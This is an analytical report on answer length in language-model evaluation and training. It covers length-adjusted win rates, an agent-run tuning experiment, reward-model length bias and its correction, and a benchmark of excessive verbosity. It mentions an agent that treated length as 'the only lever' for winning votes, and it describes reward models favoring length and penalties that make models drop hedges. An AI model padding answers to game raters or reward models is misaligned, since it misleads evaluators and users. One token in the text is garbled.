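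A developer can also tell the model how much to write. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to obey word limits. As the limits varied, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper treats this as a sign that the score can still be manipulated. But some lengths may suit the requests better than others, in which case part of the change was a real improvement that the adjustment should not remove.

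The same paper argues that many requests have no correct length. Someone who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages, depending on where they will read the answer. The paper proposes putting a word limit in the request. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, so developers can no longer gain by simply making a model write more. An LLM judge compares the other answers as usual. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of AlpacaEval's requests.

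This wouldn't help a terse model much, though. The limits are maximums, so a one-word answer always complies, but the judge still compares it with a fuller answer that also complies. The judge isn't shown the limit and may keep favoring the longer one.

### What an adjustment could do for FLAN-style models

None of this work gives a length-adjusted win rate for the Flan V2 model, which won 3.2% of its comparisons with Davinci-003, or for the ShareGPT model, which won 70.5%. But the adjustments that Dubois and colleagues report for other models give a rough idea of how much these rates might change. The largest increase in their published tables was for a version of GPT-4 told to be concise, which rose from 9.4% to 21.6%, or about 170 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. The largest decrease was about 90 points, for GPT-4 Turbo told to be detailed.

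Applying these two extremes to the FLAN-style and ShareGPT models would give win rates of about 8% and 59%. The rating gap between the models would shrink from about 740 points to 480. Length bias could therefore account for a substantial part of the gap, but less than half.

This is only a rough guide, because the judge and the baseline were different and the Flan V2 model's answers may have been shorter than any in those tables. The method also has the least evidence to work with for very terse models. To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs cases where a model wrote about as much as the baseline. If a model's answers are nearly always far shorter, the tanh value stays close to −1, and the regression can't separate a penalty for brevity from a penalty for being a weak model. Regularization then attributes most of the penalty to the model being weak.

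Falcon-7B-Instruct gave the shortest answers in the published leaderboard excerpt, averaging 478 characters against the baseline's 2,049. Adjusting for length raised its win rate from 2.1% to 4.0%.

An adjusted win rate also doesn't predict how well a terse model would do if it wrote more. The regression assumes that answers get longer while everything else that affects the judge stays the same. A real model would have to add content, and the BLOOMZ translations showed that the text a model adds when it can't stop early may be only partly useful.

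## Whether task accuracy and talkativeness trade off

FLAN-style models combine high benchmark scores with low win rates, which makes it look as if developers must choose between an accurate model and a talkative one. People who say this could mean any of three things:

- Accuracy and talkativeness are incompatible, so whatever makes a model write more also makes it less accurate.
- The two are compatible, but common tuning datasets give a model one at the expense of the other.
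- The conflict is mostly an illusion, because many benchmarks mark down correct answers for their format.

If task accuracy and talkativeness are incompatible, models that write more should score lower than others tuned from the same base. If the conflict comes from the datasets, combining different kinds of data should remove most of it. If it comes from the formats, it should disappear on benchmarks where the score doesn't depend on how a model writes its answer.

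### Ten assistants from one base model

RSI Arena is a good test of whether accuracy and talkativeness are incompatible because all its models started from the same base, a pretrained NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters. In late September 2026, Huang and colleagues gave each of ten AI agents 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 for its own running costs and up to six days to turn the base model into the best assistant it could. They named no benchmark and told the agents only that held-out tests and human evaluators would decide the result. All ten agents fine-tuned the model on public instruction data, most often the Tülu 3 collection, and six then trained it on preferences.

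The researchers ran the finished models on 20 benchmarks. To put the scores on one scale, they measured how far each model had moved from the untuned base toward NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own tuned version:

$$\text{progress} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{base score}}{\text{NVIDIA Instruct's score} - \text{base score}}$$

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model scored 34.2 and NVIDIA Instruct scored 64.3. A model that scored 57.9 had closed 79% of that gap, or 23.7 of the 30.1 points. A model's overall progress is the median of these percentages over the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points.

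For the human ratings, visitors to a research conference and a website asked their own questions and voted between two unnamed models. After the researchers removed hasty and otherwise unreliable votes, 1,291 remained, and they fitted the ratings to the 795 from comparisons without web search. The table lists the models by style-adjusted rating:

| Model trained by | Benchmark progress | Median answer (tokens) | Rating | Style-adjusted rating |
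|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 519 | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 454 | 1,043 | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 335 | 992 | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 523 | 1,064 | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 342 | 983 | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 394 | 962 | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 358 | 967 | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 269 | 913 | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 326 | 936 | 934 |
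| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 61 | 796 | 887 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (reference) | 100% | – | 1,182 | 1,094 |

Benchmark scores mostly matched human ratings. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the plain ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The correlation was highest for WildBench, at 0.95, and Arena-Hard, at 0.85. Both use an LLM judge to grade chat answers, so they may favor longer answers, as people do. But the correlation was also high for SciCode (0.82), which tests scientific programming by running the code, and for GPQA Diamond (0.77). Competition mathematics was the exception, with correlations of 0.10 for one contest and −0.30 for another.

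Voters also preferred longer answers, which won 72% of the decisive votes overall. The longer answer won 57% of the时 votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A model's median answer length correlated with its plain rating at 0.78, so length predicted the ratings about as well as benchmark progress did.

If accuracy and talkativeness were incompatible, as claimed, the correlation between answer length and benchmark progress should be clearly negative. The rank correlation in the table is about 0.5, though that could be chance with so few models. The model with the most benchmark progress wrote the second-longest answers.

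### The best mathematician came eighth

The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 is the clearest case of high accuracy with low ratings. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while no other agent's model got above 20%. It also had the best MMLU-Pro score, but human raters ranked it eighth of the ten models.

This model was trained on long worked reasoning, and its correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 reasoning tokens. The human test allowed only 2,048 new tokens per answer and hid the reasoning from voters. In 8.6% of the model's answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the software forced the model to write a final answer immediately. Huang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning followed by a brief reply can raise a model's benchmark score but lose it votes.

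That conflict is real, but it is narrower than one between accuracy and talkativeness, because the model wrote a great deal where voters could not see it. A higher token limit, or training on fuller answers after the reasoning, might have fixed the problem, but nobody tried either. Mathematics also made up only about 12% of visitors' questions, so even a huge lead in it could not have won many votes.

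### What a second round of training changed

In October the agents got another three days and half the original computing budget to improve their models. Each received the 213 to 276 comparisons that had included its own model, along with the votes. Huang and colleagues then ran a second human test, using NVIDIA Instruct, which had not changed, as the common reference. The table shows the gaps for five of the models before and after, in rating points relative to NVIDIA Instruct.

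| Model trained by | Median answer (tokens) | Gap | Style-adjusted gap | Benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 | 41% → 45% |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 | 32% → 33% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −199 → −102 | −92 → −24 | 57% → 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 | 76% → 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −220 → −205 | −112 → −125 | 35% → 35% |

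The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. In the first round, a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. The paper also gives a median of 473 characters, which would normally be about 100 tokens, so that figure probably covers a different set of comparisons. For the second round, the agent fine-tuned the model on a broad mixture that included the winning answers from its comparisons, repeated 60 times. It also added a new system prompt and a setting that discourages repetition. The median answer became eight times as long. With style held equal, the model's expected win rate against NVIDIA Instruct rose from about 23% to 45%, and its benchmark progress rose slightly.

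#### Why the adjusted rating rose too

The DeepSeek-trained model gained 305 points before the rating was adjusted for length and formatting and 172 after, so those two factors account for less than half of its gain.

Some of the remaining gain probably comes from better answers. The model had three more days of training on more data, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 14.9 to 26.9. Its new system prompt also included an instruction never to refuse a harmless request.

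The adjustment may also have missed part of the effect of length. It uses one coefficient for all models, which reflects the average value of extra length in comparisons where both answers were mostly several hundred tokens long. Growing from 61 tokens to 508 probably adds more that users need than growing from 300 to 450, and the regression attributes the extra benefit to the model's strength. The first-round coefficient was also very uncertain (0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37), and the second-round coefficient was 0.39. If the first estimate was too low, the adjustment corrected too little for the terse model's short answers in the first round and so exaggerated its later gain.

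NVIDIA Instruct, the reference, also adds some noise. Its adjusted rating in the first round had an interval from 990 to 1,200, and any error in that rating shifts all ten gaps by the same amount. Such an error could easily account for the median gain of only 28 points across the ten models, but not for the DeepSeek-trained model's 144-point lead over that median.

#### Gains without longer answers

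The Step-trained model gained 98 adjusted points while its answers stayed the same length, so people must have liked something other than length. The Kimi-trained model wrote longer answers, and its score fell slightly.

The Astra-trained model shortened its median answer by about 40% and stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct on the adjusted ratings, while its benchmark progress rose to 87%. But the shorter answers lost it votes, and its unadjusted gap behind NVIDIA Instruct widened from 21 points to 93, which lowers its expected share of wins from 47% to 37%. In an extra round of direct comparisons, NVIDIA Instruct beat it 39 times and lost 18.

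Across all ten models, the change in answer length had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the change in the adjusted gap, just short of statistical significance. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its model to write more.

The changes in benchmark progress and in the adjusted gap had a correlation of −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against a trade-off, because benchmark scores changed by a median of only two percentage points, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Huang and colleagues also ran each agent only once, on a single base model.

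### Points lost to format

The MiniMax-trained model's answers got longer, its adjusted gap shrank by 68 points, and its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points. Much of that fall came from answer format, so the trade-off is smaller than it looks. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of the model's 1,584 answers lacked the required "Answer:" line, up from 80 in the first round, and its score dropped from 48.3 to 4.7. On MMLU-Pro, which also tests knowledge but extracts answers by different rules, its score rose from 59.2 to 61.0, which indicates that the model had not lost its scientific knowledge.

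Format probably explains only part of the decline, even here. If the GPQA Diamond score had not changed, the model's median progress would have been about 45%, compared with the reported 39% and the original 57%. The model also scored lower on SuperGPQA, another knowledge test, and on IFBench. Unreadable answers may explain some of the SuperGPQA loss, but the IFBench loss is harder to dismiss as a formatting problem because that test measures whether a model follows precise instructions about form.

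The GLM-trained model shows the same pattern in reverse. In the first round it scored 2.6 on a long-document test because 400 of its 485 answers lacked a required prefix. After the second round it scored 17.4, presumably because it had learned to write the prefix, but its adjusted gap to NVIDIA Instruct hardly changed.

A strict scoring rule can by itself create a trade-off between measured accuracy and talkativeness. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, giving a bare answer to a share $s$ of the questions, chosen at random, and a full sentence to the rest. Its exact-match score is $0.8s$, which is 40% if it writes full sentences half the time and zero if it always does. A rule that accepts the answer inside a sentence gives it 80% whatever the value of $s$. A model can do well under both rules if it answers briefly when asked to, so even the strict rule doesn't make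 accuracy and talkativeness incompatible.

### Training on the longest answers

In early 2024, two research groups tried selecting training examples by length alone. Their models are now several generations old, but the experiments are still useful because they lengthened the training answers without using data from another source.

Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca's set of 52,000. They compared the result with models tuned on all of Alpaca and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had picked and written by hand. With GPT-4 as the judge, the longest-answer model won 46.3% of comparisons with the LIMA model and lost 28.3%. In a human test with 425 judgments, raters were told to ignore length and chose the longest-answer model over the one tuned on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

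AlpacaEval gave a more modest picture. These win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and have no length adjustment:

| Llama-2-7B tuned on | Mean answer length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 586 | 2.7% |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,360 | 2.7% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 3.2% |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.0% |

Tripling the length of the answers raised the win rate by half a percentage point. Having GPT-3.5 improve the training answers nearly doubled the win rate, although the model tuned on them wrote slightly less. As that model trained, its answers mostly got shorter while its win rate kept rising.

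The researchers could also compare answers of similar length, because their prompts changed how much the Mistral-based models wrote. Both LLM judges still preferred the model tuned on the longest answers, which now averaged 184 tokens, to the one tuned on all of Alpaca, which averaged 197. Prompting could still have affected this comparison, because a model prompted to write more paragraphs than usual may pad them.

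The tuning did not reduce accuracy. Untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Tuning on the longest answers raised that average by about one point, and tuning on the rewritten ones raised it to 56.4%.

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also tested fine-tuning on only the longest answers, using Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM, with GPT-4 as judge. The winning score is the share of wins minus the share of losses, plus one, so 1 means an even match. Models trained on the 1,000 longest answers scored 1.45 on Alpaca and 1.14 on Dolly against models trained on the full datasets. On WizardLM, whose answers are longer and come from a stronger source, the model trained on the 1,000 longest lost, and it took about 4,200 examples to beat the full dataset.

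Models trained on the shortest answers scored only 0.15 to 0.21 against models trained on the full datasets, which means their losses exceeded their wins by about 80 percentage points or more.

Shen's benchmark results are more informative, because they include a random selection of the same size. These are averages over seven tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and BBH:

| Llama-2-7B tuned on | Average score |
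|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 46.2 |
| 1,000 random Alpaca examples | 47.9 |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 49.9 |

About half of the improvement over the full dataset came from training on fewer examples, and the other half came from choosing long ones. Longer training answers were therefore associated with slightly higher accuracy here, not the lower accuracy we would expect if accuracy and talkativeness were incompatible.

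Length bias in the judge could still have inflated the preference results. Shen checked 50 of the wins over the full-Alpaca model by hand and found four in which GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer because it was more detailed. When instructed to ignore length, GPT-4 gave the same verdicts 94% of the time. This is only mildly reassuring, since a biased judge may not be able to follow that instruction.

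### Mixing academic and conversational data

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when developers combine academic tasks with conversation in the training data, using two pretrained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. For the larger model, the task-style data consisted of 56,200 examples, many of them reading comprehension and mathematics problems. The conversational data was LIMA, whose answers run to several paragraphs.

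The larger model scored higher on 34 benchmarks when tuned on the task data, but GPT-4 preferred the version tuned on LIMA 60.7% of the time. The researchers then tuned the same base model on LIMA plus 1,000 random task examples. This mixed model came very close to the full task-tuned model on the benchmarks and won 46.7% of its comparisons with the LIMA model. With 300 test prompts, that win rate is consistent with an even match. The smaller model, tuned on LIMA plus 5,000 task examples, won 65.1% of its comparisons with its LIMA-only version.

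Jha and colleagues used no human raters and did not analyze answer length, though they noticed that the LIMA models wrote more and used more bullet points. GPT-4 may have favored those traits. Even so, a model that wins by being wordy and keeps its benchmark scores is both accurate and talkative, which counts against the claim that the two are incompatible. Wang and colleagues had a similar result with their human + GPT mixture, which had the best benchmark average of all their 13-billion-parameter models and won more than half of its comparisons.

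#### The Aya model

The best comparison with a FLAN-style model comes from a multilingual project that includes human votes. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tuned the 13-billion-parameter mT5, the same base as mT0, on data in 101 languages. They kept a lot of academic material but had reviewers remove templates with faults such as producing very short or empty answers. They added translated datasets, chatbot answers and about 200,000 examples from native speakers.

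mT0 and Aya, two models built from the same base model, had almost the same accuracy on four tests of reasoning and language understanding, averaging 72.9% and 73.9% respectively. On open-ended requests, however, mT0's answers averaged 49 characters and Aya's 310. Human raters preferred Aya about 80% of the time.

The four accuracy tests used the probabilities of the answer options, so neither model had to write anything and format can't explain this result. Length bias probably explains some of the preference, but the annotators also complained about content. They found Aya repetitive and sometimes wrong, but more complete and less nonsensical than its rivals. mT0 also answered some Hindi and Arabic prompts in English.

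Üstün and colleagues also varied the mix of their data while keeping the total at 25 million examples. "Templated" data here means existing datasets, most of them academic, turned into instructions.

| Mixture | Templated | Translated | Written by native speakers | Accuracy, four tests | Reading comprehension (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-heavy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| Human-heavy | 30% | 45% | 25% | 73.9 | 77.9 |
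| Translation-heavy | 20% | 70% | 10% | 73.9 | 77.8 |

The template-heavy model was the most accurate on these tests, by about one point. But GPT-4 preferred the translation-heavy model's answers 47% of the time and the template-heavy model's 31%; the rest were ties. The researchers released the translation-heavy version. It was also clearly better at translating into English, so more academic data did not help on every benchmark.

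They credit the preference to the more fluid, open-ended datasets they chose to translate. Average answer length in the training data is an unlikely cause, because their figures for each source imply a mean of about 515 characters for the template-heavy mixture and 520 for the translation-heavy one. Either mixture could still contain many one-word answers, however, and these counted as much as long ones because their training, like BLOOMZ's, gave every example equal weight.

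This comparison is the best evidence that accuracy and talkativeness trade off at all, and the trade-off is small. It comes from the choice of training data, but the effect is much weaker than the FLAN-style results suggest. A model can have both qualities, as Aya and the mixed models did. Scoring formats explain some large losses on particular benchmarks, but not mT0's unpopularity. A developer who trains almost entirely on short academic answers gives up a lot of human preference for little or no gain in accuracy, while one who already has a balanced mixture may have to give up a point of accuracy or preference for a modest gain in the other.

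## Training for preference, and answers that become too long

Developers can make a terse model more popular by tuning it on better examples or by training it on people's choices between answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If people favor longer answers more than the content justifies, training on their choices can keep lengthening answers after the extra text stops being useful.

### How a slight preference grows

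As with InstructGPT, a reward model learns from raters' choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If the longer answer won more often in the training pairs, scoring long answers higher will predict raters' choices better than chance, so the reward model can learn to favor length even though nobody designed it to. Length is also much easier to detect than whether an argument is sound.

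Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose a longer answer scores 0.1 higher than a shorter one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, in the form that reward models use, it should win $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%, of comparisons. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that training would produce if it ran all the way to its optimum. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies

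$$\frac{\pi(\text{long})}{\pi(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{long})}{\pi_0(\text{short})} \times e^{(R_{\text{long}} - R_{\text{short}})/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the exponent is 2.5 and the ratio grows about twelvefold. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would write the longer one 92% of the time after it. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it moves the model toward it.

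### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this kind of training does besides lengthening answers. The study trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method at the time, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human choices between answers to open questions, Stack has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote under good and bad instructions.

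Answers got longer on all three datasets, and rewards rose. To measure how much of the rise came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin before and after training. Suppose 100-token answers get a reward of 0 and 200-token answers get 0.8, both before and after training, and the model only switches from the short answers to the long ones. The average reward rises by 0.8, but no bin improves, so the whole gain comes from length.

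| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

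The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers after training were short enough to fall in the same length bins as answers from before training. With a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, though the total gain was much smaller. Stack's answers were already near the length limit before training, which may be why length explains less of the gain there.

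The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

For WebGPT, the target length $L$ was 156 tokens. Any answer of that length earns a reward of 1, and any answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64. The model trained on this reward won 56% of its comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained on the learned reward won 58%. With 500 test prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

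The last row of the table makes it less likely that the judge was simply counting words, at least for WebGPT. The longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens there and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so answers became more descriptive as they grew. The learned reward did little that a length rule could not do, but the answers may still have improved.

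All of these win rates come from a panel of 12 simulated raters that ran on OpenAI's models. The researchers warn that such raters may themselves be biased toward longer answers, and therefore put more weight on the reward measurements.

The bias toward longer answers grew at each stage. Always picking the longer answer would have matched only 55.7% of WebGPT's human labels, but among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model matched 61.5% of held-out labels, so it had learned little besides length. On most training pairs its prediction stayed close to 50%, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

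### What the countermeasures cost

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from getting longer at several points in the process. Each cell below gives the mean answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash means there was no usable result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
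| Triple the drift penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescale the rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Leave long answers out of training | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Subtract a penalty for length | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balance the preference pairs by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add answers to other prompts as losers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed most of the growth in length with almost no drop in win rate, but on RLCD it lowered the win rate by nine points. No countermeasure worked in every setting. The judge's bias toward longer answers could also explain some of the losses.

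Balancing the preference pairs means discarding some so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary PPO. A reward model can therefore learn something other than length if the data contain it. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced pairs picked the preferred answer 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

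### Newer reward models and the overshoot

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models for length bias while holding correctness fixed. For each GSM8K problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with the original and expanded versions.

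| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the long correct solution | Long, after the fix described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model, the oldest, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of about equal length, and its 83.7% score comes almost entirely from differences in length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. The Allen Institute's model picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% when it was long. Lengthening a solution could introduce errors that deserve a lower score, but probably not often enough to explain a 25-point drop.

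Developers had trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the old preference for length. Such a correction can go too far, as length control can, because longer answers often have better content. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 words for length alone, and answers 100 words longer also tend to deserve 0.6 points more for their content. A developer who looks only at scores and lengths sees scores rise by 1.0 point per 100 words and subtracts all of it. If two answers are equally good, the longer one now loses 0.6 points per 100 extra words.

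The usual checks for length bias in reward models can miss it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction for this bias. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models scored longer answers lower after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so the second measurement is the relevant one for training.

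Fein and colleagues' own fix works inside the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these lists over long correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

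This closed most of the gap in three of the four newer models and barely changed their accuracy on concise solutions. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method needs examples that vary in length but not in correctness, which are easy to make for arithmetic but much harder for advice.

#### Side effects of a length penalty

A length penalty can shorten answers as planned but also make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a reward minus a penalty for each token. At the highest penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and MMLU scores held steady. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a factual question, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused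 neither change.

The researchers' explanation is that hedges add tokens and reward models already score them lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty cut the rate at which reward models chose it by about 23 points on average. A length penalty adds to the pressure to drop such phrases. It is less clear why accuracy fell so far when the answers were only a sixth shorter.

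Newer training methods can still make answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version with rescaled rewards raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, and its answers grew during training before shrinking to 1,178 tokens. An LLM judge gave the scores, but longer answers can't explain this gain.

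### Measuring answers that are too long

Expert raters have sometimes marked down long-winded answers, but ordinary preference tests don't show how much of an answer was unnecessary. In January 2026, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced YapBench, which measures this on 304 requests that need very little text. The requests include 60 unclear inputs (such as "help" or a row of dots), 126 questions with a single short answer, and 118 requests for one line of code.

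Each request has a baseline, which the paper defines as the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. In practice its authors wrote the baselines and trimmed them through internal review. A model's score on a request is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{answer length} - \text{baseline length})$$

For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is "0". A reply that also gives Fahrenheit, atmospheric pressure and the effect of impurities runs to 147 characters and scores 146. The overall index is the average of the median scores in the three categories. Lower is better. These are 10 of the 76 models:

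| Model | Unclear input | Short fact | One line of code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
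| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, and the spread between models is more useful. GLM-4.7 wrote about a twentieth as much excess text as GLM-4.5, an earlier model from the same developer, so wordiness depends heavily on choices in training. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be chance. The tests used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), so the models may behave differently in a chat application.

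Some of the extra text was wrong as well as unnecessary. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any model can answer its questions. A model that answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of France gets a perfect score of zero, the same as one that answers "Paris". A FLAN-style model would probably do very well on YapBench because its answers are short, which is also why it does badly in preference tests.

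### Do people want short answers to simple requests?

There is little evidence that someone who asks for a capital city wants a one-word answer, though it seems obvious. YapBench cites earlier research for this claim and does not test it. One of its two main sources is an interview study by Juneja, Lamba and colleagues (2024), *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, which found that people mostly want explanations of search results for complex and critical tasks. That finding fits the claim, but the study was about explaining why a search engine returned a page and did not examine how long a chatbot's answer should be.

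In actual conversations, however, people tended to rate longer answers higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. In written comments, software detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and requests for longer ones from 24%. A hand check suggested that the software caught only about a fifth of such requests, so both figures are undercounts.

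The median answer in that data was 57 words long, and the analysis left out answers of one or two words. People who wanted more than 57 words in 2023 might find a typical answer of several hundred words too long.

The same study found evidence that people's preference for longer answers depends on the request and the person. The preference was stronger when the prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial. It was weaker in later conversations among people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would roughly disappear in someone who asked for brevity every time, though few participants came close to doing that.

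### A capital city, a headache and a broken loop

Consider three requests to the same assistant. The lengths below are rough judgments, and another reader might double or halve some of them.

| Request | What a good answer contains | Suitable length | Effect of a 60-word default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 1 word | 59 unnecessary words |
| I've had a headache for three days. Should I worry? | Signs that need urgent care, likely causes, what to try, a question about symptoms | 150 words | Something important goes missing |
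| Why does my loop skip the first item? | The corrected line and the reason for the mistake | 30 words | Padding around the fix |

The average of the three suitable lengths is about 60 words, and an answer of that length suits none of the requests.

For the capital, extra text mostly costs reading time. A sentence noting that Sydney is larger might interest a student, who could also ask.

The headache question is different because a short answer can be true and still dangerous. "Probably not, most headaches pass" leaves out that a sudden, severe headache, or one with fever and a stiff neck, needs urgent attention. But a 600-word answer could hide the same warning. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a study of 11 people, who tended to scan the longest answers to their health questions for relevant parts. They often missed the assistant's follow-up questions or thought they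 were rhetorical, yet when asked, they tended to say they valued the longer answers. For the headache question, order matters as much as length, and the warning signs should come near the start.

To fix the loop, the user needs to replace `range(1, len(items))` with `range(len(items))`. A sentence explaining that Python counts from zero may prevent the next mistake. If the bug came from a flaw in the program's design, 30 words would be too few. The user may not know which kind of bug it is, so the length of the answer has to depend on the diagnosis.

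A flat reward for length makes the first and third answers worse in order to improve the second. A flat penalty does the reverse.

### Fitting the length to the request

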